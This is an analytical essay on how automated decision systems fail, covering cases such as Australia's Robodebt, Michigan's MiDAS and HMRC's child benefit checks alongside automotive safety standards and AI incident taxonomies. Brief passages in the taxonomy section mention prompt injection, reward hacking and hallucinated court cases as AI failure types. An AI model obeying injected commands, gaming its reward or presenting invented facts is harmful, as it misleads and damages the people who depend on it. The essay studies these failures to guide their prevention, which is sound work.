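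The second rollout began with 50 new enquiries a week and rose to 100 in late April 2026. It uses ferry and rail records as well as flight records, starts with the payroll check again, and leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. As of April, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

### A year's wages divided by 26

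HMRC's travel records were incomplete, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, produced false conclusions from tax records that were often accurate.

The scheme looked for people who had earned more while on benefits than they had reported to the welfare agency. Australian law required the agency to assess a claimant's earnings fortnight by fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for the year or for the length of a job. If the person did not supply more detail, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights it covered.

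This example uses invented figures and simplified benefit rules. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, and for 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
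|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | none claimed | $500 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit implied by averaging | not claimed | $50 |

Her tax record shows $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. That income would reduce her benefit by $450 a fortnight, so the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by $450 thirteen times. It sends her a demand for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

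Averaging would have been harmless if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. It causes an error here because a benefit can't fall below zero. Under these rules, anyone earning more than $1,100 a fortnight gets no benefit, so earnings above that amount make no further difference. Averaging counts that surplus from her high-earning months as income in the months when she earned nothing.

If a recipient finds her old payslips and enters her pay for each fortnight, the debt disappears. The scheme therefore had a rule for using the missing fact, so the failure counts as context ignorance under the information test. The domain assumption was that people on benefits have steady earnings, which is unlikely for people who go in and out of work.

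According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. The Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence patently unreliable. The Federal Court had found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Justice Bernard Murphy, approving a class-action settlement in 2021, counted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

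### What Australian officials had been told

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the robodebt scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the law. A Human Services paper of June 2014 set out the scheme's main features without mentioning the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

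That November, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation. David Mason, a policy director there, wrote that his branch would not support the proposal because the law "specifies that employment income is assessed fortnightly". The scheme ended five years later for the same reason. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Mason's email. It also reports that two officials at Human Services had misgivings because nobody had tested the plan with policy, legal or outside experts, and that one of them felt too short of time to delay it.

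LSJ says there is no evidence that the legal advice itself reached Human Services at the time, but the department did know of the objection. Early in 2015 it told its minister, Scott Morrison, who then held the social services portfolio, that the plan would probably need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no change was needed. The Royal Commission found that this misled Cabinet and that Morrison allowed it to happen by not asking why the advice had changed. Morrison, who apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, rejects the finding about himself.

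Officials handled later warnings in much the same way. The Commission found that they misled the Ombudsman about the earlier advice during a 2017 investigation of complaints. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. This explains some of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's 57 recommendations, such as one that departments should have to document why they leave legal advice in draft. NACC (2026), a report by the national anti-corruption commission, covers the conduct of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to the anti-corruption commission.

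At least some Robodebt officials knew that averaging income was legally doubtful, but they did not know what any particular person had earned in any particular fortnight. Much of the argument about Robodebt comes from treating one of these facts as a rebuttal of the other.

### Michigan and Arkansas

Internal legal advice made the Australian errors worse by assuming that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission, in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, called this an "extraordinary assumption". A computer system in the American state of Michigan went further and classified people as having lied.

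Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. One of its methods spread an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks, which produces the same kind of error as Robodebt. When the two reports differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether they had deliberately given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Someone who did not reply within ten days could get an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed money.

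For nearly two years, MiDAS could make a fraud finding without a person looking at the case. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018 that Michigan's unemployment agency had reviewed the findings and judged 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated ones to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of 22,589 in which staff had played some part. An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated cases had put the rate at 93 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much human review helped, but it does suggest that review reduced errors and still left far too many.

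The information test gives a mixed result here. If the system had used each week's actual pay, many of the discrepancies would have disappeared. But a real discrepancy is not necessarily fraud, because people misread forms and employers make mistakes. Fraud depends on intent, which wage records don't show. The designers' rule assumed fraud when intent was unknown. If the agency wanted to penalise only dishonest people, that rule was wrong, and better wage data would not have fixed it.

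The clearest defect was in Arkansas. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care a disabled person should get. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software sorted people into groups using some of the answers. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the lawsuit revealed that the software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes-related problems, and that the coding for cerebral palsy was wrong, Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in March 2018. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours. Correcting the code would have restored those hours without any change to claimants' answers or the policy. The algorithm's designer helped find the mistakes. Claimants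 had little chance of finding them because nobody had explained how their answers determined their hours.

But many people lost care even though the software treated them exactly as the department intended. Lecher also describes an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because the man was an amputee. The code had no error in that case and the answer was literally true, but the form had no place to record the reason, which the software needed. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the new system because the department hadn't given the public proper notice of the rule, so the court didn't have to choose between these explanations.

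### Paying claims on trust

In all of these cases the state doubted people who were telling the truth. During the Covid-19 pandemic American states had the opposite problem.

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed. Applicants could certify their own eligibility, and at first they did not have to prove past earnings. States were overwhelmed with claims and wanted to pay quickly, so they approved many with little or no human review. Criminals applied in other people's names. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, estimated in September 2023 that fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the money paid.

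This is adversarial exploitation on a huge scale, so it easily passes the adversary test, and it passes the information test nearly as easily. In September 2022 the Department of Labor's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments by looking for Social Security numbers that were used in several states, belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, or were linked to suspicious email addresses. All of this information was in some government database. California's state auditor found in January 2021 that the state had not been checking whether claims were in prisoners' names and had paid about $810 million on such claims.

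Every benefits agency lacks facts about its claimants, so missing facts did not distinguish these systems from those with honest claimants. The gaps became so expensive because people went looking for them. In a system that relies on claimants' honesty, an ordinary error loses a little money here and there, but thieves who find one can use it thousands of times.

Closing the gap then hurt other people. At the end of 2020, California froze about 1.1 million claims it suspected of fraud, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that more than half were legitimate. Within a few months, the cause of harm to those claimants had changed from other people's deception to the state's lack of information about them.

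### Who had the missing fact?

Explaining the benefits cases requires separating what the designer did not know, what information the machine lacked, and what the organisation running it could find in its own files or by asking.

| Case | Missing fact | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | the agreed payday | the employer and the claimant |
| Child benefit, payroll check | whether the claimant still worked in the UK | HMRC |
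| Child benefit, Dublin | the drive home | the claimant |
| Robodebt | pay in each fortnight | the claimant and the employer |
| MiDAS | why two reports differed | often only the claimant |
| Pandemic fraud | whether the applicant was who they claimed to be | other government databases |

The missing payroll check and the unrecorded drive from Dublin led to the same letter and the same suspended payment, but they need different explanations. HMRC could have found the payroll information in its own records. It could have learned about the drive only by asking, though it could also have avoided the error by leaving alone people for whom it knew its records were useless, as it now does.

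"Choosing not to look" also covers different kinds of conduct. HMRC was careless. It dropped the payroll check because it was short of trained staff, and the National Audit Office found that it did so without considering the wider consequences. Australian officials continued using their method despite a written warning that it was unlawful. The British work and pensions department's conduct fell between these two. It didn't foresee the payday problem, but later understood it well and defended it in court for two years. The automated system lacked the relevant information in all three cases, so examining the system alone could not show which kind of conduct was responsible.

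### Policy, law and ignorance

All this might suggest that blaming ignorance is too generous to the government. On that view, Robodebt was an unlawful policy that saved money by inventing debts, and the computer's lack of fortnightly pay data is a distraction. Before the scheme, officers had often obtained pay details from employers. The government chose a method that did not need those details because getting them costs money.

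This explanation has considerable merit because it fits what the officials had been told and accounts for why the scheme went on for years after people started complaining. It also explains why "the system didn't know" can sound like an excuse, since a department can hardly cite missing information in its defence if it builds a system without that information and profits from the omission.

Unlawfulness and missing information are compatible explanations here, because the scheme broke the law by not obtaining information. The Act made entitlement depend on each fortnight's income, and the scheme used averages without finding out what that income was. The law also partly determines which facts count as missing. In the United Kingdom, the Court of Appeal notes that the statute behind Universal Credit allowed ministers to write rules that average a person's earnings, but they chose not to. Under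 such rules, the same arithmetic would have been lawful, and pay in a particular month would have mattered much less.

A benefits agency's requirements are often in a statute, which reduces the guesswork about what the principals wanted that kept coming up in trading and ranking. Parliament wrote the statute before the harm occurred, and the agency can't revise it to suit its defence. Judged by the Act, the Australian scheme had an acceptable aim, recovering real overpayments, but relied on a false belief about earnings.

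The answer is less clear if the scheme is judged instead by what the government of the day wanted. Ministers wanted savings, and a scheme that found only real debts would have saved less. If they would have kept the scheme even with a full understanding that the debts were false, the cause was a bad objective. The record shows that they ignored warnings, which is strong evidence that they were to blame but weaker evidence that they would have kept the scheme with that understanding. The policy view also fits some cases much better than others. Nobody at HMRC gained anything by sending letters to families in Belfast who had been on holiday, and the pandemic programmes lost far more money than any treasury would choose to lose.

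### Who had to supply it?

The agencies acted on incomplete information and mostly left claimants to supply what was missing or bear the consequences.

In the first child benefit rollout, people who had travelled to most European countries got a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC had already stopped their payments, and it gave them a month to send bank statements, travel bookings, a letter from the child's school and medical records. It handled over 22,500 calls. Robodebt could require payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. In Michigan, people had ten days to answer a message they might never see. The mothers in the Universal Credit case were worse off in one respect, because there was nothing they could send. The department suggested they ask their employers to change the payday. Two did, but their employers refused to run a separate payroll for a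 few people.

HMRC could have done the checking itself with little effort. It could check its own payroll records more easily than a mother could collect four kinds of document, and once it had trained the temporary staff to do a simpler check, they finished all the open cases in a few weeks. For land border crossings, the claimant is the only source of information, so asking her is reasonable, but it matters whether her payments continue while she answers.

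The agency's conclusion when a claimant doesn't reply also matters. MiDAS could treat people who didn't reply as having committed fraud, and Robodebt estimated their earnings by averaging their income. HMRC ended their payments, so the 9,010 claimants it counts as ineligible may include some who were living in the United Kingdom the whole time and never opened the letter.

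## Do standards and incident databases separate these causes?

Unlike courts and auditors, who sort out causes after a failure, engineers who write safety standards have to divide them up beforehand, because each standard must state which hazards it covers. If missing context were a distinct cause, one might expect it to have its own heading in those standards or in the databases where researchers label AI failures.

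### Three standards for one car

Road vehicle standards have the most developed separation of these causes. ISO 26262 (2018) covers malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards in a car that has not malfunctioned or been attacked. Its scope statement (ISO, 2022) excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a feature, and limits the standard to functions whose safety depends on "proper situational awareness" obtained through complex sensors and software.

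Software defects and hardware faults fall under ISO 26262, and most adversarial exploitation falls under ISO/SAE 21434. Context ignorance and objective misspecification both fall into the remaining category. The automotive standards therefore separate context ignorance from defects and most attacks, but not from objective misspecification.

ISO 21448 was needed because the older standard, ISO 26262, implicitly assumes, according to Koopman and Widen, that a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. One driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its makers had programmed it to. This was not a malfunction by the definition above, but it broke traffic law and led to a recall.

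### Insufficient specification and insufficient performance

ISO 21448 attributes the hazards it covers to two kinds of *functional insufficiency*. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, and a *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the technology can do. Either can stay harmless until a *triggering condition* on the road causes dangerous behaviour.

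*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of each. A motorway driving system may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. A lane-changing system's radar may have too short a range. In both cases the car lacks a fact about the road, so both could be context ignorance. They differ because the designers overlooked the sign but may have fully understood the radar's limits, just as the lift designer understood that the controller couldn't identify passengers.

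The payment program's failure could fall under either heading, and the man would lose his money in both cases. The specification was insufficient if nobody asked for a link to the hospital database, but if the office asked for one and the matching software missed one admission in ten, the software's performance was insufficient.

Insufficient specification also includes bad rules. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of a car whose specified braking is too weak for a particular situation. An engineer could write that specification even with every relevant fact available, so the category includes both missing facts and wrong instructions.

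Czarnecki and Kuwajima come closer to isolating missing context. They classify conditions on a road by whether each one affects the chance that dangerous behaviour ends in harm, and whether it affects the system's input. Their examples are for a car that relies on a camera.

| | Affects the input | Does not affect the input |
|---|---|---|
| Affects harm | an obstacle ahead | road friction |
| Does not affect harm | the obstacle's colour | can be ignored |

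Road friction, like the hospital stay, affects the outcome but never reaches the system. But in this model a triggering condition has to affect the input, because it works by making a component give a wrong output. Suppose the camera correctly detects a stopped car and the software brakes as it would on a dry road, but the road is icy. No component has made an error, so the ice isn't a triggering condition. Analysts would consider the ice when judging how severe a crash could be. If they blamed anything for the crash, it would probably be a specification that allowed too little stopping distance. They would then record the clearest kind of missing context as a specification problem.

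The standard's definitions don't settle such cases. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that they are circular, because the standard explains hazardous behaviour and functional insufficiencies in terms of each other. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, so the definitions may change.

Koopman and Widen instead criticize the standards for concentrating on crashes. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Often a taxi had stopped because it couldn't handle a situation safely. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but not when a fire engine needs the lane. None of the incidents definitively hurt anyone, and a hazard analysis limited to collisions would miss them.

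### Leveson's control loop

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that does separate a system's picture of the world from its rule for acting. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without any part breaking.

In STAMP, a *controller* is a person or computer that acts on a process. Its *control algorithm* is the rule it uses to choose actions, its *process model* is its picture of the process's current state, and *feedback* is the information that keeps this picture up to date. In the benefits office, the controller is the payment program, the control algorithm is the rule about two missed Mondays, the process model is the claimant's file, and the feedback is the record of who signed in.

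*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) applies the model to the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's legs vibrated when they deployed during the descent, and the computer received a signal that the lander had touched down. The computer's process model then placed the lander on the ground while it was still in the air. The computer shut down the descent engines, as its specification required, and the lander hit the surface at about 50 mph. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only call this the most probable explanation.

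In this analysis, false feedback leads to a wrong process model, which leads to the unsafe action. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* describes a faulty process model as "inconsistent, incomplete, or incorrect" and shows several possible causes, including sensors that work badly, feedback that arrives late or never, and missing external information.

STAMP therefore classifies missing context as a flaw in the process model and a misspecified rule as a flaw in the control algorithm. But an incomplete process model, like the missing hospital record, can result from a defect, an attack or a gap between databases, so an analyst who reports one still has to explain what caused it.

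It can also be hard to tell a faulty process model from a faulty control algorithm. The lander could have survived the false signal if its control algorithm had ignored touchdown signals until it was close to the ground. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) ran into this difficulty in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, which applies STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to a driverless car. They identified 103 scenarios that could lead to one hazard, the car getting too close to a pedestrian, and kept the 55 that were relevant to ISO 21448. Most of the scenarios they dropped were hardware and network failures.

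Graubohm and colleagues found it unnecessary to separate errors in the control algorithm from deficits in the process model for the car's control units, because they could not tell the possible causes apart. For example, low sun might blind a sensor and lead to late braking, whether the failure was attributed to the algorithm or the process model. One such condition could contribute to more than 40 scenarios, and a scenario could have up to 14 possible contributing conditions.

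This is evidence that the causes are hard to separate, but only at the design stage. Graubohm and colleagues were analysing a general plan of a car, so they had no logs to read or code to rerun. An investigator with the lander's software could at least check how it would respond to a correct touchdown signal.

### Why Leveson's school avoids root causes

Engineers who use STAMP generally don't try to name one root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides on STAMP-based accident investigation, lists "root cause seduction" among the common traps. Believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's mistake or a technical failure and fix that, but not the management process that produced it. The organisation then has the same accident over and over, which the slides compare to a game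 of whack-a-mole.

Another, more theoretical reason is that an investigator who describes an accident as a chain of events has to decide where the chain starts, and could usually have gone back one event further. Pressure to cut costs may not appear in the chain because it isn't an event. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causation that are no longer complete.

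STAMP's view allows missing context to be one cause among several, and it fits the cases in which two faults were jointly responsible. But it means STAMP can't be used to show that missing context was *the* cause of a failure.

### Labelling incidents from the news

Incident databases, by contrast, start with harms that have already happened. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of such cases, drawn mainly from press reports. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed a system for labeling them, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Annotators record what a system was for, how it worked, and which technical causes led to the harm. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain, or "potential" if they only think it likely.

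In the first trial, researchers and engineers labelled 41 incidents, 12.4 percent of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes, and marked 51 percent of all their labels as only "potential". The labels aren't mutually exclusive, and they don't show whether each cause was necessary or whether one led to another.

The annotators can rarely find the technical causes in the news reports. Pittaras and McGregor have them identify the system's goal, look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use those incidents' labels and their own expertise to infer the likely methods and then the likely failures. This is a sensible way to work with reports that lack detail, but a wrong guess about one incident can influence the labels on later ones, so label counts partly reflect what earlier annotators believed.

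By 2024, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. On 9 July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gave these as the five most common technical failures at each level of certainty:

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
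| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these is simply "missing context". Judging by its name, the closest is "incomplete data attribute capture", which would fit a program whose records have no field for a hospital stay. It is among the top five only as a potential failure. That makes sense, because journalists can find out that a system made a mistake much more easily than they can find out which facts its input left out.

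Other labels probably include some cases of missing context. A benefits program trained only on healthy claimants might count as having a limited dataset, and its mistake about the man in hospital might count as a generalization failure. So nobody can use these counts to estimate how often missing context causes harm.

The scheme also leaves out causes that aren't technical. The 2022 paper's worked example is a 2017 incident in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the original post. GMF has labels for the translation error, but none for the fact that the police didn't know what the post said, which they could have learned by asking a colleague.

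### Later schemes

An earlier scheme, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), had no label for missing context either. It divided failures into 11 intentional types, caused by an adversary, and 6 unintentional types. It defined an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which describes the stopped allowance quite well. But the six unintentional types, such as reward hacking, side effects and incomplete testing, don't separate bad objectives from unfamiliar surroundings.

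*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses missing context more directly. It covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and bank accounts. Its framework includes *system factors*, which come from how developers built the agent; *contextual factors*, which come from the agent's task and surroundings; and *cognitive errors*, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. One contextual factor is information that the agent can't get. In the paper's example, a customer service agent usually looks up a person's past orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup.

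No published label is closer to context ignorance than the contextual category. However, the category also includes unclear instructions and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent will read. It therefore covers some misspecified objectives and adversarial exploitation as well as missing facts.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and contextual factors can blur. For example, an agent's reward function is part of the system, but it expresses a goal that comes from the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a correction, or to use both. Missing information is also hard to classify. When a programming agent fails to fix a bug because it never saw all the error messages, they mention a possible fault in the code connecting the agent to its tools, which is a system factor. But they also list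 poor visibility into tools as a contextual factor, with unseen logs as the example.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, labelled 499 publicly reported incidents with 14 types of failure. They applied one type, "failure to comply with contextual norms", 36 times. It means that a system didn't meet its users' expectations, for instance by producing gibberish, and despite its name has little to do with missing facts.

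Malicious use was by far the most common label, with 198 incidents, many involving faked images, voices or videos of real people. Li and colleagues also found 56 cases of hallucination, where a system presents something false as fact. Some of these caused harm only because a second failure followed. When lawyers submitted court cases that a system had invented, Li and colleagues count both the invention and the lawyers' failure to check it as necessary for the harm.

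*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses to AI failures, although its introduction presents a taxonomy of "systemic AI failures". The researchers collected 9,705 press articles and found descriptions of a response in 6,893 of them. Their 32 labels cover responses such as restricting a feature, taking legal action or denying the problem. A company might restrict a feature after a bug, an attack or a missing fact, so the label doesn't identify the cause.

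### What agreement between coders can show

Someone who wanted to establish missing context as a category could write a careful definition, give it to several coders and see whether they applied it to the same incidents. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and each labels 10 of them as missing context. They agree on 90 of the 100, but 85 of those are incidents that neither labelled. Of the 15 that at least one coder labelled, both labelled only five. If each had picked 10 at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because most incidents would get no label from either. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

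Few of the incident studies report a figure for agreement between annotators. Pittaras and McGregor mention that later versions of their data could be required to meet a standard for it. Li and colleagues had two coders label most of the incidents independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus, but this does not measure how often the coders had differed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between people coding types of harm but did not remove them.

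Mert Cemri and colleagues did measure agreement between coders in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), a study of groups of language-model agents working together on a task. They reported a kappa of 0.88 for a scheme with 14 types of failure. Their coders had an advantage over people who work from the news, because they could read complete records of what the agents had written to one another. The coders had also revised the definitions together after comparing their answers.

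Even the scheme by Cemri and colleagues has no single label for missing context. An agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, because the conversation history was lost, or because it didn't ask for clarification. The scheme lists these as three types of failure, with lost history under specification issues and the other two under misalignment between agents. Close agreement among annotators on these labels would not show that the failures have a common cause.

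Coders could also agree on a single label that covers several causes. If they were asked to mark every case in which the benefits office's program had no record of the hospital stay, their kappa could be 1, even though the label would cover the crashed import and the deleted sick note as well as the unconnected database.

Coders may also agree on a label only because they share a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that a benefits office means well. In *Scope Determined (D) and Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, Daniel Berry and colleagues divide the requirements a project can miss into those that would extend the system's purpose and those the system needs to fulfill the purpose people have already decided on. An exception for hospital stays seems to be of the second kind if the office had set out to pay everyone who was still entitled. If it had set out only to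 pay people who signed in, the exception would extend the system's purpose.

Low agreement would be just as hard to interpret, because it might mean that the categories overlap or only that the reports left out information the coders needed.

### The limits of public reports

Much of the evidence in these databases can't support a claim about causes. Li and colleagues call their analysis strictly correlative. They also expect the press to over-report sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfakes, and to under-report problems in design or development, which companies have little reason to reveal. Malicious use may well be common, but it is also the easiest cause for an outsider to recognise. A missing database link is less likely to make the news, and the person harmed by it may never learn that it was missing.

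Paeth and colleagues point out that blaming an AI system for a harm involves a counterfactual claim, as a repair test does. They think this claim will sometimes be impossible to check, even for the company that runs the system, because it may not have logged the system's inputs and outputs. Compulsory reporting would help, but it could not recover data that was never logged.

Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep records of agents' activity and make them available to investigators. For most kinds of failure, these logs would be much better evidence than a newspaper article, but they would contain only part of the evidence needed to identify missing context. The payment program's log would show that it read the man's attendance record and stopped his money, but not that he had been admitted to hospital. An investigator would have to learn that from someone else.

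## Does naming the cause change the remedy?

Once investigators know that the man was in hospital, the benefits office still has to decide what to change. Each of the four causes has a usual remedy, but each remedy does not prevent some failures.

| Cause | Usual repair | A failure that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Software defect | Test the code against its specification | The specification never asked for hospital records |
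| Objective misspecification | Rewrite the rule | The rule excuses illness, but the program can't tell who is ill |
| Context ignorance | Supply the missing fact | No rule uses the fact |
| Adversarial exploitation | Control and log access to records | Nobody uploaded a sick note in the first place |

A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than wasting money on the wrong repair. After the Lion Air crash, pilots received a description of MCAS and a procedure for overriding it, which treated crews' lack of knowledge as the main problem. Boeing was still working on a change to the software when the Ethiopian flight crashed less than five months later.

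Suppose, as an invented example, that the office wrongly stops 100 payments a year and can afford only one remedy. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that missing hospital records cause the errors and a 40 percent chance that the rule does. The right repair would prevent 90 wrongful stops and the wrong one none, so connecting to the hospital database would prevent 54 on average and rewriting the rule would prevent 36. Writing to claimants before stopping their money would prevent 70 in either case. An office that can't tell which cause is responsible should therefore send the letters. If it knew the cause, it could choose the right repair and prevent 20 more wrongful stops.

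An investigation that settled the question would let the office prevent 90 wrongful stops a year instead of 70. If the letters alone prevented 90, the office could choose its remedy without knowing the cause.

### Limits on orders

Like the letters, limits on what a system can do may work without a diagnosis. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires some of these limits. Brokers used to let some fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any check, which traders called naked access. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access made up 38 percent of daily US share trading. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November.

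Under the rule, a broker's system must check each order before it reaches an exchange. It has to reject orders that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. It also has to reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. A size limit will stop an order that is a thousand times too big whether it came from a bug, a typing mistake or a thief. The checks take time, though, and avoiding that delay was one reason fast traders wanted naked access.

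The rule already applied to Knight Capital when its router ran out of control in 2012. Knight had a limit of its own, but it wasn't connected to the router. The firm paid $12 million and became the first that the SEC penalised under the rule. A limit is also software that somebody has to specify and install, so it can fail for the same reasons as the system it guards.

A case in London better illustrates what size limits can do. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed that figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Two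 regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no limit that would have rejected the whole order.

It is hard to say which of the four causes this was. The algorithm followed its instructions, the bank didn't want to sell $444 billion of shares, and nobody attacked it. But a stricter limit would have worked without anyone identifying the cause.

Limits on the size of each action miss harm that comes from many ordinary-sized actions. The mutual fund's order in the flash crash reached the exchange in small pieces, and a stopped allowance is a small sum, even if losing it is serious for the claimant. An agency can instead limit how many actions a system takes, as HMRC did in its second child benefit rollout. This gives staff a chance to notice an error before it affects thousands of families, though it doesn't protect the first families affected.

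### Trading pauses

A five-second pause helped end the fall in E-minis in 2010, and US exchanges have since added pauses for individual shares. Under a system called *limit up-limit down*, which began in 2013, a share can't trade more than a set percentage away from its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent for large companies. If the price is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The limit would have prevented shares from selling for a penny, regardless of why nobody else was buying.

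Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC research note. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they can't do this reliably while some of the shares are paused. A safeguard for one security can therefore remove information that people need to price another.

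A badly chosen threshold may even encourage selling. In January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved 5 percent, and closing the market for the day if it moved 7 percent. Falling prices triggered both on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Critics thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped again, although Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too.

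### Checking before payments stop

In a benefits system, the equivalent of a trading pause is to keep paying while somebody checks the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before their payments end, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while challenging a mistake.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend this right to disability benefits. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. A court can weigh all of these without a theory of why errors happen. But the Court also thought that disability decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to improve, whereas welfare decisions often turned on whether to believe the claimant. A hearing helps most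 when the claimant has the missing fact, so the usefulness of even this general remedy depends partly on what kind of fact is likely to be missing.

Review by officials also works only if they have the missing fact, which HMRC's staff didn't.

### Harm from harmless instructions

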